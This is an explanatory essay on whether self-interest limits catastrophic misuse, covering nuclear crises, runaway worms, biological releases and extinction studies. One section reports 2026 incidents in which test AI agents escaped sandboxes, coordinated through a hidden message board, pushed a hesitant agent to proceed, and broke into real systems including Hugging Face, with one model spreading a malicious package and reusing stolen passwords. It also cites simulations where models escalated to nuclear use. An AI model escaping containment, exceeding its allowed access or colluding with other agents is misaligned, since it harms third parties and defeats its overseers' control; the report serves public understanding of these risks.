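After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert, and that September he said he was not bluffing about using every weapon available to defend Russian territory. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American intelligence agencies had put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon at about half if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops at Kherson. In November 2022 Russia withdrew those troops across the Dnipro River and used no nuclear weapon. The retreat did not threaten Putin's life or rule, which may be why he could accept it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what he would do if either were threatened.

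Experts disagreed about the danger at the time. In History News Network's *Surveying Cold War Historians on the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, four of six historians thought the situation less dangerous than the worst moments of the Cold War, one thought it equally dangerous and one thought it more dangerous. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who studies nuclear risk, was far more worried. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared each year of the war to one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. At one chance in six a year, the chance of three years without a nuclear war is 58 per cent, so his estimate could be right even though no nuclear war has happened.

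Russia loosened its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to cover conventional attacks that critically threaten its sovereignty or territory. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and still a senior official, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Most readers took both statements as posturing, but they were still public nuclear threats, made over social media posts.

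Governments have also begun to debate AI's role in such decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

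In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender. All-out nuclear war was rare. No lives were at stake, and officials who play war games also escalate more readily than real leaders have. But Khrushchev drew back because his country would be destroyed and because he wanted to live to see communism win. An AI adviser has no such reasons unless its training gives it an equivalent, so its advice might push a frightened leader towards escalation.

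The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (December 2024) examines how human decisions about advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if the AI did what its users wanted. The Center, a research group concerned with the worst possible futures, counts reckless use as well as deliberate harm. It considers war perhaps the most worrying route, because new technologies have often proved destructive through war and some AI-enabled weapons look feasible soon. Biological weapons and autonomous cyberweapons concern it most, since they could be cheaper than nuclear weapons and harder to regulate. It is less worried about drones, because someone has to manufacture them. The Center also thinks automating military command could make decisions more careful, or could speed up escalation and give hackers a target.

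The analysis ranks dangers but does not estimate the probability that any of them leads to extinction. The crises described here support the ranking. Every leader who came close to accepting national destruction did so during a war or when expecting one, and most of them wanted their side to survive. In the Cuban crisis, Castro was the leader most willing to see nuclear weapons used, but he did not control them. Cheap weapons would remove that protection, because a state in his position could use its own AI-designed pathogen without anyone's permission.

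### Eighty years without nuclear use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, despite wars in Korea and Vietnam, a border war between the Soviet Union and China, and several wars between India and Pakistan. In some of these, a nuclear power accepted defeat or stalemate instead of using its weapons. This record is the strongest evidence that leaders' wish to survive holds them back.

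Nuclear weapons have not been used in war for 81 years, but that record is too short to show that the risk is small. The rule described for surveys gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3.7 per cent a year. Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, after considering higher and lower figures. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, he argues, the world would have had only a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 60 years. If it were 0.1 per cent, the world should expect to last 1,000 years and so survive ten or more crises as bad as 1962, which he finds hard to believe.

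His lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and participants disagreed widely about that. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at 1 in 100. The table shows what several estimates imply if a crisis like that happens once every 60 years.

| Source of estimate | Chance that the crisis led to nuclear war | Average yearly risk | Chance of surviving ten such crises |
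|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy | 1% | 0.02% | 90% |
| Hellman, minimum | 10% | 0.2% | 35% |
| Kennedy, lower figure | 33% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Kennedy, upper figure | 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

If Bundy was right, a risk well below 0.1 per cent a year is quite believable, and Hellman's reason for ruling it out fails. Hellman knows that a record of no wars can't show which of these rows is right. A separate essay by Hellman compares the record to a series of coin tosses that all came up tails. Someone who saw only the results would learn little, but someone who saw one coin teeter on its edge before falling would have reason to think heads was possible. Near misses provide the same kind of evidence, as long as historians can agree on how near they were.

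Survivorship also limits the evidence, because people can study only the crises that left somebody to study them. In 2010 Ćirković and Bostrom, with Anders Sandberg, called this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow" ("anthropic" here means "to do with humans" and doesn't refer to the company). Suppose someone thinks a crisis like the Cuban one is equally likely to have a 50 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of ending in war. If a war would leave historians alive, learning that there was no war should cut the person's confidence in the higher figure from 50 to about 34 per cent. If a war would have killed everyone, nobody could have observed one, and on the view behind the anthropic shadow the person's confidence should stay at 50 per cent. Some philosophers reject that view, because people are still less likely to survive if the danger is high.

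Survivorship bias probably has little effect on the evidence from 1962. On Allison's figures, a war would have killed perhaps 200 million people in the United States and the Soviet Union, out of more than 3 billion in the world, and historians in countries such as Brazil or New Zealand would have recorded it. The long peace is therefore evidence that nuclear wars are uncommon. Survivorship bias matters much more for weapons that could kill everyone, such as a pathogen that spread everywhere, because anyone alive to check the record would find no such catastrophe, however high the danger had been.

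Few leaders have been tested, too. By a rough count, a hundred people have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945, and few of them have faced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Even if all of them had, the record, like that of mass killings, could not rule out that 3 in 100 leaders would use the weapons in such a crisis. At that rate, if AI gave 1,000 rulers, generals and militia commanders a weapon of that power, 30 might use it.

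## Weapons and malware that spread further than their users intended

Unlike a leader who fires a nuclear missile at a chosen city, someone who releases a virus, whether it infects people or computers, chooses only where it starts. How far it spreads depends on how many victims it can infect, how often they come into contact and how fast somebody responds. The self-interest argument relies on people wanting limited damage, but people who want that can still cause far more with weapons like these.

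### Why the aim fixes only the starting point

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections each infection causes. If R is below 1, the outbreak fades, and each starting infection leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) infections, counting itself. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows until it runs short of victims or something else lowers R.

A small error in estimating R can cause a very large error in predicting the outcome. Suppose someone releases a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on a network with 10 million vulnerable computers. They think R is 0.9 and start the worm on 100 computers, expecting about 1,000 infections. If R is actually 1.1, the simplest epidemic model gives about 1.8 million.

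Starting small doesn't limit the spread much either. If the number of infected machines doubles every hour, starting with one machine instead of 1,000 delays the outbreak by about ten hours, but it still grows just as large.

Spread slows once each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average. If each infection initially causes four others (an R of 4), this happens when three-quarters of the possible victims are immune, repaired, disconnected or dead. Gas and radioactive fallout drift instead of copying themselves, and they thin out with distance, so the amount released limits the harm.

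### Worms that did little harm per machine

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he hoped would spread widely without anyone noticing. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked the worm by faking a positive result, so Morris made it install another copy one time in seven anyway. He underestimated how often the worm would try each machine. A computer that the worm tried 70 times ended up with about ten extra copies, all competing for its processor.

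Morris and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late to help. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, estimated that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. GAO warned that the worm could have caused widespread damage with a few changes to its program.

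Morris's motives limited the damage each copy of his worm did, because he left out anything that would destroy files, but they did not limit the number of copies.

Most experts believe the United States and Israel built the Stuxnet worm to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, though neither government has admitted it. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Almost none of them were harmed, because its makers designed it to do damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. They also set it to expire in June 2012.

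Stuxnet is the best example of users' aims limiting the damage even after their weapon spread further than they intended. Building it took a great deal of work and detailed knowledge of one factory, and few attackers can do that much work or have that knowledge. The target was also unusually easy to tell apart from everything else. No known germ can distinguish an enemy from an ally as reliably as Stuxnet identified its target.

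### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry worm of May 2017 locked the files on computers it infected and demanded $300 or more to release them. Within days it had infected over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry was partly the result of a weapon spreading further than its owner intended. It exploited a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for its own spying, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tools.

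The WannaCry attackers collected only about $140,000, less than a dollar per infected computer. They had no reliable way to tell who had paid, and victims soon heard that paying was pointless. A criminal who wanted money would have done better with fewer victims and a working payment system. But once the worm was running, its makers could not slow it down. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread by registering a web address he had found in the code. He did not know at the time that the worm checked that address before spreading further.

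NotPetya appeared six weeks later, on 27 June, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day. According to a 2020 American indictment, Russian military intelligence officers were behind it. They had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, a tax program that most Ukrainian businesses used, and NotPetya reached its first victims through the program's updates. It displayed a ransom demand, but not even the attackers could have restored the files, so money was not the aim.

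The attackers' choice of a Ukrainian tax program shows that they were targeting Ukraine. The malware then spread through office networks, using the same leaked flaw as WannaCry and passwords it found on infected machines. Many international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their business. The shipping company Maersk had the tax program on a single computer in Odesa, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg, and the infection disrupted its ports around the world. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It recovered the records its network needed to run only because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana before the attack.

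| Company | Business | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx (through its subsidiary TNT) | Parcels | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | About $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

These losses total about $2.3 billion. The usual figure for the whole attack, $10 billion, was a White House estimate. Since the six companies account for less than a quarter of it, the estimate depends on the losses of thousands of smaller victims, few of which published figures. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, so the early company figures may be too low.

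NotPetya also did damage in Russia. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, reported an attack on its servers the same day and said it had kept production going by switching to a backup system. The steelmaker Evraz also reported an infection, and the bank Home Credit closed its Russian branches to customers. Of the infections that the Russian security firm Kaspersky detected, about 60 per cent were in Ukraine and 30 per cent in Russia. Kaspersky has many Russian customers, so its figures probably overstate Russia's share.

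It isn't certain that the spread abroad was a mistake. Craig Williams, a researcher at Cisco, read the attack as a warning to companies that did business in Ukraine. If he was right, the attackers wanted at least some of the foreign damage, but that doesn't explain the harm to Rosneft. The British government blamed the worm's "indiscriminate design" for its effect on European and Russian businesses. The attackers may have misjudged how far NotPetya would spread, or they may not have cared. Either way, their loyalty to Russia did not keep it out of Russia.

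NotPetya stopped spreading partly because of how it worked. It moved mainly through networks that were already linked and did not search the whole internet for victims. It also disabled each computer within about an hour, so that computer could no longer infect others. Ukrainian police seized the tax company's servers a week after the attack.

### Germs and fallout

In the summer of 1942, the Japanese army attacked the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi to destroy airfields that American bombers could use. As it withdrew, its biological warfare units spread cholera, plague and other diseases to infect returning Chinese troops and civilians. A Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers had fallen ill and about 1,700 had died after entering a contaminated area by mistake.

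The first of the prisoner's numbers fits the army's records, which list 11,812 soldiers of the 13th Army as falling ill during the campaign, although many of them must have had ordinary diseases. The second conflicts with the same records, which give the 13th Army 1,284 deaths from fighting and illness together. The prisoner may have exaggerated, or the records may be incomplete. There is no reliable count of the Chinese who died from the released germs. Estimates of civilian deaths in the whole campaign run to about 250,000, most of them probably from massacres.

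In 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, introduced myxomatosis to get rid of the rabbits on his walled estate. The disease kills nearly all the European rabbits it infects. Within about two years it had killed roughly 90 per cent of France's wild rabbits and spread to Britain. In Spain it later deprived the Iberian lynx of much of its food. A court fined Armand-Delille a small sum after rabbit breeders and hunters complained, and a forestry official later gave him a medal.

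In 1995 Australian government scientists were testing another virus for killing rabbits, a calicivirus, in quarantine on Wardang Island off South Australia. It reached the mainland that October, probably carried by flies, and killed about 10 million rabbits in two months. The government gave up on containing the virus and approved its general release the following year. New Zealand's government studied the results and refused to import the virus, but some farmers there smuggled it in. A careful first user is therefore not enough to contain a weapon, because other people may want to spread it further.

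The Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 went wrong because American scientists had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would take almost no part in the reaction. That assumption understated the danger, unlike those in Konopinski and his colleagues' study of atmospheric ignition. The scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

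| Case | Intended target | Actual reach | Cost | What ended or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Many computers, unnoticed | Up to 6,000 computers, many of them unusable | $200 to over $53,000 per site | Experts removed it |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | One Iranian plant | About 100,000 computers | About 1,000 centrifuges; little elsewhere | Software fixes and an expiry date |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Anyone who might pay | Over 200,000 computers | Up to $4 billion by one estimate; about 19,000 cancelled hospital appointments in England | A web address in its own code |
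| NotPetya, 2017 | Businesses in Ukraine | More than 60 countries, including Russia | About $10 billion | It disabled the machines it used to spread |
| Zhejiang-Jiangxi, 1942 | Chinese troops and civilians | Also Japanese troops, reportedly | Unknown | Local outbreaks faded, some after years |
| Myxomatosis, 1952 | One estate | Much of western Europe | Most wild rabbits; losses to breeders and hunters | Nothing ended it; it became milder |
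| Calicivirus, 1995 | Test animals on an island | Most of Australia | Rabbit meat and fur trades, though farmers gained | Nothing ended it; rabbits became more resistant |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | An evacuated test area | Inhabited islands and a fishing boat | One death within months; lasting illness and exile | The fallout dispersed and decayed |

### AI agents that left their tests

A worm repeats the instructions its maker wrote, while an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, can try another method when one fails. Its user therefore has even less idea how far it might go if it stops following instructions.

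In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software store and had found a way to reach the internet through it. Engineers erased the notes without realising their importance when they rebuilt the store on 8 July, and agents set up a new message board the same day.

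The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for answers elsewhere and ended up running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Many of them already had the answer the test required, but carried on because they had read the test's published rules and wrongly thought that the answer alone would not count.

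Agents also passed goals to one another. One agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's system would be "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Others read the board and refused to join in. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

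OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Each model had instructions to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network and had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

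One of the three cases resembles a worm's spread. In it, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library to get a fictional company to install it. The library's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm unknown to the model, and Mythos 5 used passwords from that system to get further into the firm's network.

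At first, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models said they believed everything was a simulation. After a longer investigation, it decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said, and found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack, with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Another model had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic also found a fourth case, from January 2026.

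Google and Meta have reported similar break-ins. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) links both to tests run by Irregular, the contractor that also worked on Anthropic's tests. The three companies' incidents are therefore not independent, and one contractor's mistakes may explain why so many came to light together. Those mistakes don't explain OpenAI's case, in which agents exploited unknown flaws to get out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive. The list doesn't include the number of tasks agents completed without trouble.

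The people running the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to measure a skill inside a closed environment, and nobody at either company wanted the agents to leave it and enter these systems. The problem was the agents' disobedience rather than the users' motives, although human carelessness left Anthropic's models a way out. The same failure could undo the limits that a criminal intends. If a thief sends an agent to rob one bank and wants the payment system to keep working, his wish protects everyone else only as long as the agent follows it. Any harm beyond the robbery would count as misalignment, even though misuse started it.

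The 2026 agents were easier to stop than a worm in one respect. Both companies could shut down the computers their agents ran on, and Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the test. A user who ran an agent on other people's hijacked machines might not be able to shut it down. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Amodei's warning in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of times the estimate for NotPetya. Amodei is close to the technology, but he was also arguing for slower development, and no agent has yet done anything on that scale.

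### Restraint over weapons that might rebound

People who want to live have a reason to avoid weapons that could also harm them, and sometimes they have acted on it. During the Second World War, Japanese officers planned to spread plague on the west coast of the United States. General Yoshijirō Umezu, the army's chief of staff, cancelled the plan in March 1945. By later accounts, he said it would lead to an endless battle of humanity against bacteria. He was still willing to continue the war, and five months later he was one of three members of the Supreme War Council who held out against surrender on the Allies' terms.

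Governments have used biological weapons very little since then. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because their effects were hard to predict and control, and most countries have joined the 1972 treaty banning them. The Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme but is not known to have used contagious germs in war. Russian hackers seem to have become more careful too. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft reported that the destructive malware it was seeing was precisely targeted, unlike NotPetya.

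This restraint helps the self-interest argument a good deal, because it should be strongest for the worst weapons. A ruler may risk a worm that could damage his own banks, but he has a much better reason not to release a plague that he thinks might kill him and his family.

Fear of harming their own side isn't the only explanation for how rarely states have used biological weapons. These weapons act slowly and unreliably, they invite retaliation, and a government with nuclear weapons has little use for them. Armies also don't always give up a weapon that hits their own side. At Loos in September 1915, the wind blew some of the British army's chlorine back onto its own soldiers, injuring about 2,600 of them, seven of whom died. The British went on using gas and looked for ways to depend less on the wind.

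Restraint also depends on people expecting the weapon to rebound on them. Armand-Delille relied on a wall, the Australian scientists on an island, Bravo's designers on a calculation and Morris on his one-in-seven rule, and all of them misjudged the limits. Someone who is vaccinated against the germ he releases may feel equally safe, even though it could change as it spreads.

Every case in the table stopped well short of a global catastrophe. Most of the outbreaks died out or were contained, and the two rabbit viruses, which nobody managed to stop, reached a balance with the surviving rabbits. Some of this was luck, since anyone could have found WannaCry's off switch and NotPetya crippled the machines it needed to spread. Even a fair sample of eight cases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a catastrophe rate as high as 31 per cent, and these eight aren't a fair sample of the weapons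 people might release in future. Only one involved diseases that infect people. Doctors in 1942 already knew those diseases well, and clean water stops one of them, cholera.

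## Whether extinction could follow without anyone intending it

No weapon that spread out of control in the past came close to killing everyone, so researchers have to use imagined catastrophes to judge whether a future one could. They estimate how many people would die and what would happen to the rest. The self-interest argument depends on the answer, because it assumes that misuse that goes wrong usually leaves survivors.

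### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

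They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They expect some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 1 person in 1,000 escaped infection, perhaps by living on a remote island, about 8 million people would survive however deadly the disease was. The researchers could not rule out extinction by engineered disease, but to cause it an attacker would have to reach even communities that had cut themselves off.

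Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. They thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. Secretly making huge quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases might kill everyone, but they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

In every scenario, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers had died. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), concludes that extinction by these methods is implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Even then, the actor would face severe obstacles.

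If RAND is right, intent matters a great deal, mainly because of what happens after the first wave of deaths. A dictator, a terrorist or a careless scientist might start a catastrophe that killed most people, but only someone who wanted everybody dead would have a reason to hunt for the survivors. That person would also have to outlive the collapse, or leave behind an AI that could continue without human help. Today's AI systems could not do this, because they depend on human labour.

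The finding fits human attackers better than misaligned AI. The chip-making AI in the opening example could kill everyone without aiming to. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, describes a similar danger, in which a system indifferent to human survival changes the Earth's environment on a large scale. An equally indifferent human ruler would still need a habitable planet. So if extinction usually requires intent from a person but only indifference from an AI, the self-interest argument is right that the two kinds of catastrophe differ.

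### Control first, extinction later

Critics of the RAND study object that it covered only three methods, and that an AI far more intelligent than the researchers might find others. They also think it set the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone they defeat. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, surrendered. An AI, or a group of people using one, might similarly gain control of the world after killing a tiny fraction of its population. It could then kill the rest by any method, over any length of time.

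This objection addresses most of the obstacles that RAND found. An actor already in control would not have to hide what it was doing, and isolated communities could not hold out forever. No one would be left to rescue them, as Allied armies rescued the Netherlands.

But a conqueror still needs a reason to kill. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in the Second World War, it wanted the country's food and industry, and most Dutch people survived. It also wanted the Jews dead, and it killed about three-quarters of those living there. The objection therefore shows that extinction would be much easier for an actor that already wants it, but does less to show that a person who wanted power would go on to cause it.

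Such a person might still cause extinction slowly if, like the ruler with a court of 10,000, he let everyone outside his court die and the court later died out.

### What terrorists could do

Terrorists are nowhere near controlling the world, so they would face all the obstacles RAND describes. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) judge it extremely unlikely that terrorists could cause extinction or the global collapse of civilization in the near or medium term.

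They think engineered organisms are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let a small group attack all of humanity directly. This would take extraordinary skill, although biotechnology is getting easier to use. They are somewhat reassured that a group's members must share its aim, since far fewer ideologies could unite a group around killing everyone than could inspire one disturbed individual to try.

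A group could instead try to provoke others into doing the damage, for example by tricking a nuclear power into believing that a rival had attacked it. That would work only if leaders reacted in a particular way, probably during an already tense crisis, so someone planning extinction could not rely on it.

Terrorists might also disable protection against some other threat. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, a saboteur who delayed the mission to deflect it could kill everyone without attacking anyone directly. The timing would have to be right, because the date of impact is fixed, whereas governments can reschedule a summit or repeat a test. Saboteurs need not want extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that radical environmentalists might wreck a project to cool the climate because they objected to interfering with nature.

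Finally, an attack with limited aims could make the world less able to deal with a different danger. After an attack with an engineered germ, governments might restrict biological research so heavily that scientists could not respond to the next natural pandemic. After a large conventional attack, they might divert money and attention from worse risks to fighting terrorism. Or a government might rush out a superintelligent AI to hunt for the attackers, removing its safeguards to save time.

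The weakness of these last routes is that a second threat has to arrive while the world is unprepared. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting the Earth in the next century is 1 in 120,000. If an attack left the world unable to deflect one for ten years, the chance of being hit in that time would be about 1 in 1.2 million, and many people might survive the impact. A distracted world would have more to fear from wars and new technologies, which are more likely dangers than asteroids.

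Kallenborn and Ackerman think skill and luck can substitute for each other. A crude assassination takes little skill but could start a war between great powers, as the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand did in 1914. His killers wanted Austria-Hungary out of the Balkans. AI could supply some of the skill that direct attacks require, but it could not easily arrange a suitable political crisis or asteroid.

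### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best-studied way that people seeking victory could kill a large part of humanity. Burning cities might send soot into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out and it could dim the sun for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts two sets of estimates. Xia and colleagues (2022) expect more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect much less soot to form and spread, and so less severe effects.

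Xia and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show how the expected famine grows with the size of the war:

| War | Nuclear weapons used on cities and industry | Killed directly | Without enough food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
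| United States, Russia and others | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop trading food, give people half of the grain meant for animals, and ration food to keep as many people alive as possible. In the largest war, the calories from the main crops fall by about 90 per cent after three or four years. Even so, roughly a billion people out of the 6.7 billion in the calculation would have enough to eat. Australia would do best, because its wheat would still grow.

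Trade or new sources of food would save lives, and *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the longer-term effects depend heavily on how food production adapts. But if governments collapsed, they could not distribute food efficiently, and more people would die.

A committee of American scientists reviewed the field in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025) and concluded that uncertainty builds up at each step, from the choice of targets to the fires, the soot, the climate and the harvest. Researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study*, the committee wanted less attention to extreme cases. Its assessment left out radioactive fallout, so it does not cover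 every way a war could kill distant people.

Scientists' positions in this disagreement partly match where they work. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have questioned these findings. Ross criticises the laboratories and thinks their interests affect their judgement, but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. In 2027, a United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war.

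The dispute matters a great deal for civilizational devastation but less for extinction. Even the highest of these estimates leaves about a billion people alive, and both RAND and ÓhÉigeartaigh think a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly. For devastation, Xia and colleagues' figures imply that the larger war between India and Pakistan would kill more than twice as many people as Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold requires, while Reisner's imply that it might fall well short.

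The science also affects how strongly self-interest restrains leaders. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering any retaliation could still starve in the cold that followed. Researchers now call this "self-assured destruction". If he was right, the wish to survive should make leaders more cautious than the planners of 1961, who did not know of the effect. But the risk will deter a leader less if he doubts the models or has a well-stocked bunker.

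### Mirror bacteria

An organism that kept spreading by itself might cause extinction without anyone hunting down the survivors. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror bacteria", artificial bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary of their concern, such bacteria would probably resist the organisms that normally eat bacteria and get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists described the potential risk as one of "unprecedented scope and scale" and called for a halt to attempts to make mirror bacteria.

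Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought one was probably at least a decade away. Researchers who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 found it easier to agree that nobody should create a living mirror cell than to decide which related work to restrict, because individual mirror-image molecules could make useful, long-lasting medicines.

This danger doesn't fit well with RAND's finding that extinction needs a determined actor. If the warning is correct, a scientist hoping for a new drug could release an organism that, with no further help, reached remote communities or killed the plants and animals they ate. RAND did not examine this case, so its finding covers only the methods it looked at. However, the warning is about an organism that doesn't exist, and the scientists did not claim that it would kill everyone.

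The episode also gives some support to the self-interest argument. Several of the scientists who signed had been interested in making mirror cells and changed their minds when they understood the risk. Such restraint works only if someone identifies the danger in time and others believe the warning. AI that speeds up laboratory work could leave less time for this, though it could also help find such dangers earlier.

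Estimates of the risk from engineered diseases vary widely and rest mostly on judgement. Ord puts the chance that such diseases cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that other researchers consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, and that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high. Ord ranks misaligned AI as the greater danger, which is consistent with the self-interest argument, but his figure for engineered diseases isn't small, and it doesn't separate accidents from attacks.

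### Whether survivors would recover

A catastrophe that left survivors could still lead to extinction later. RAND warns that a much smaller and poorer population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

The number of survivors may matter less than where they are. Suppose a disease spared 1 person in 10,000 at random. A town of 20,000 would have about two survivors, and a village of 500 would have a 95 per cent chance of having none. Many survivors would be alone and would not know how to grow food. If the survivors were instead the whole population of a few islands, they would still have families, farms and working communities.

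The epidemics that followed European colonisation of the Americas are a partial comparison. They killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The population as a whole survived, although many individual peoples did not. Unlike most people today, the survivors already knew how to live without electricity or global trade.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used how long humans and their closest ancestors have survived to estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. If 800,000 survivors grew in number by 1 per cent a year, they would take about 925 years to reach 8 billion. Over 1,000 years, the natural risk of extinction would add up to roughly 0.1 per cent, or about 11 per cent if the survivors were 100 times as vulnerable as their ancestors. The researcher Seth Baum has warned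 that the historical estimate ignores how much modern people depend on fragile systems, so the survivors' risk could be well above 0.1 per cent. They might also still have the weapon that caused the collapse.

As with lesser attacks that run out of control, a small chance of extinction after each collapse could add up if collapses were far more common than deliberate extinctions. Nobody knows how common either would be, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers total extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined.

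### Intent and the worst plausible outcome

The table lists the worst outcome these researchers consider plausible for each of four kinds of aim, but not how likely each outcome is.

| Aim | Worst plausible outcome | How it could happen | What might leave survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
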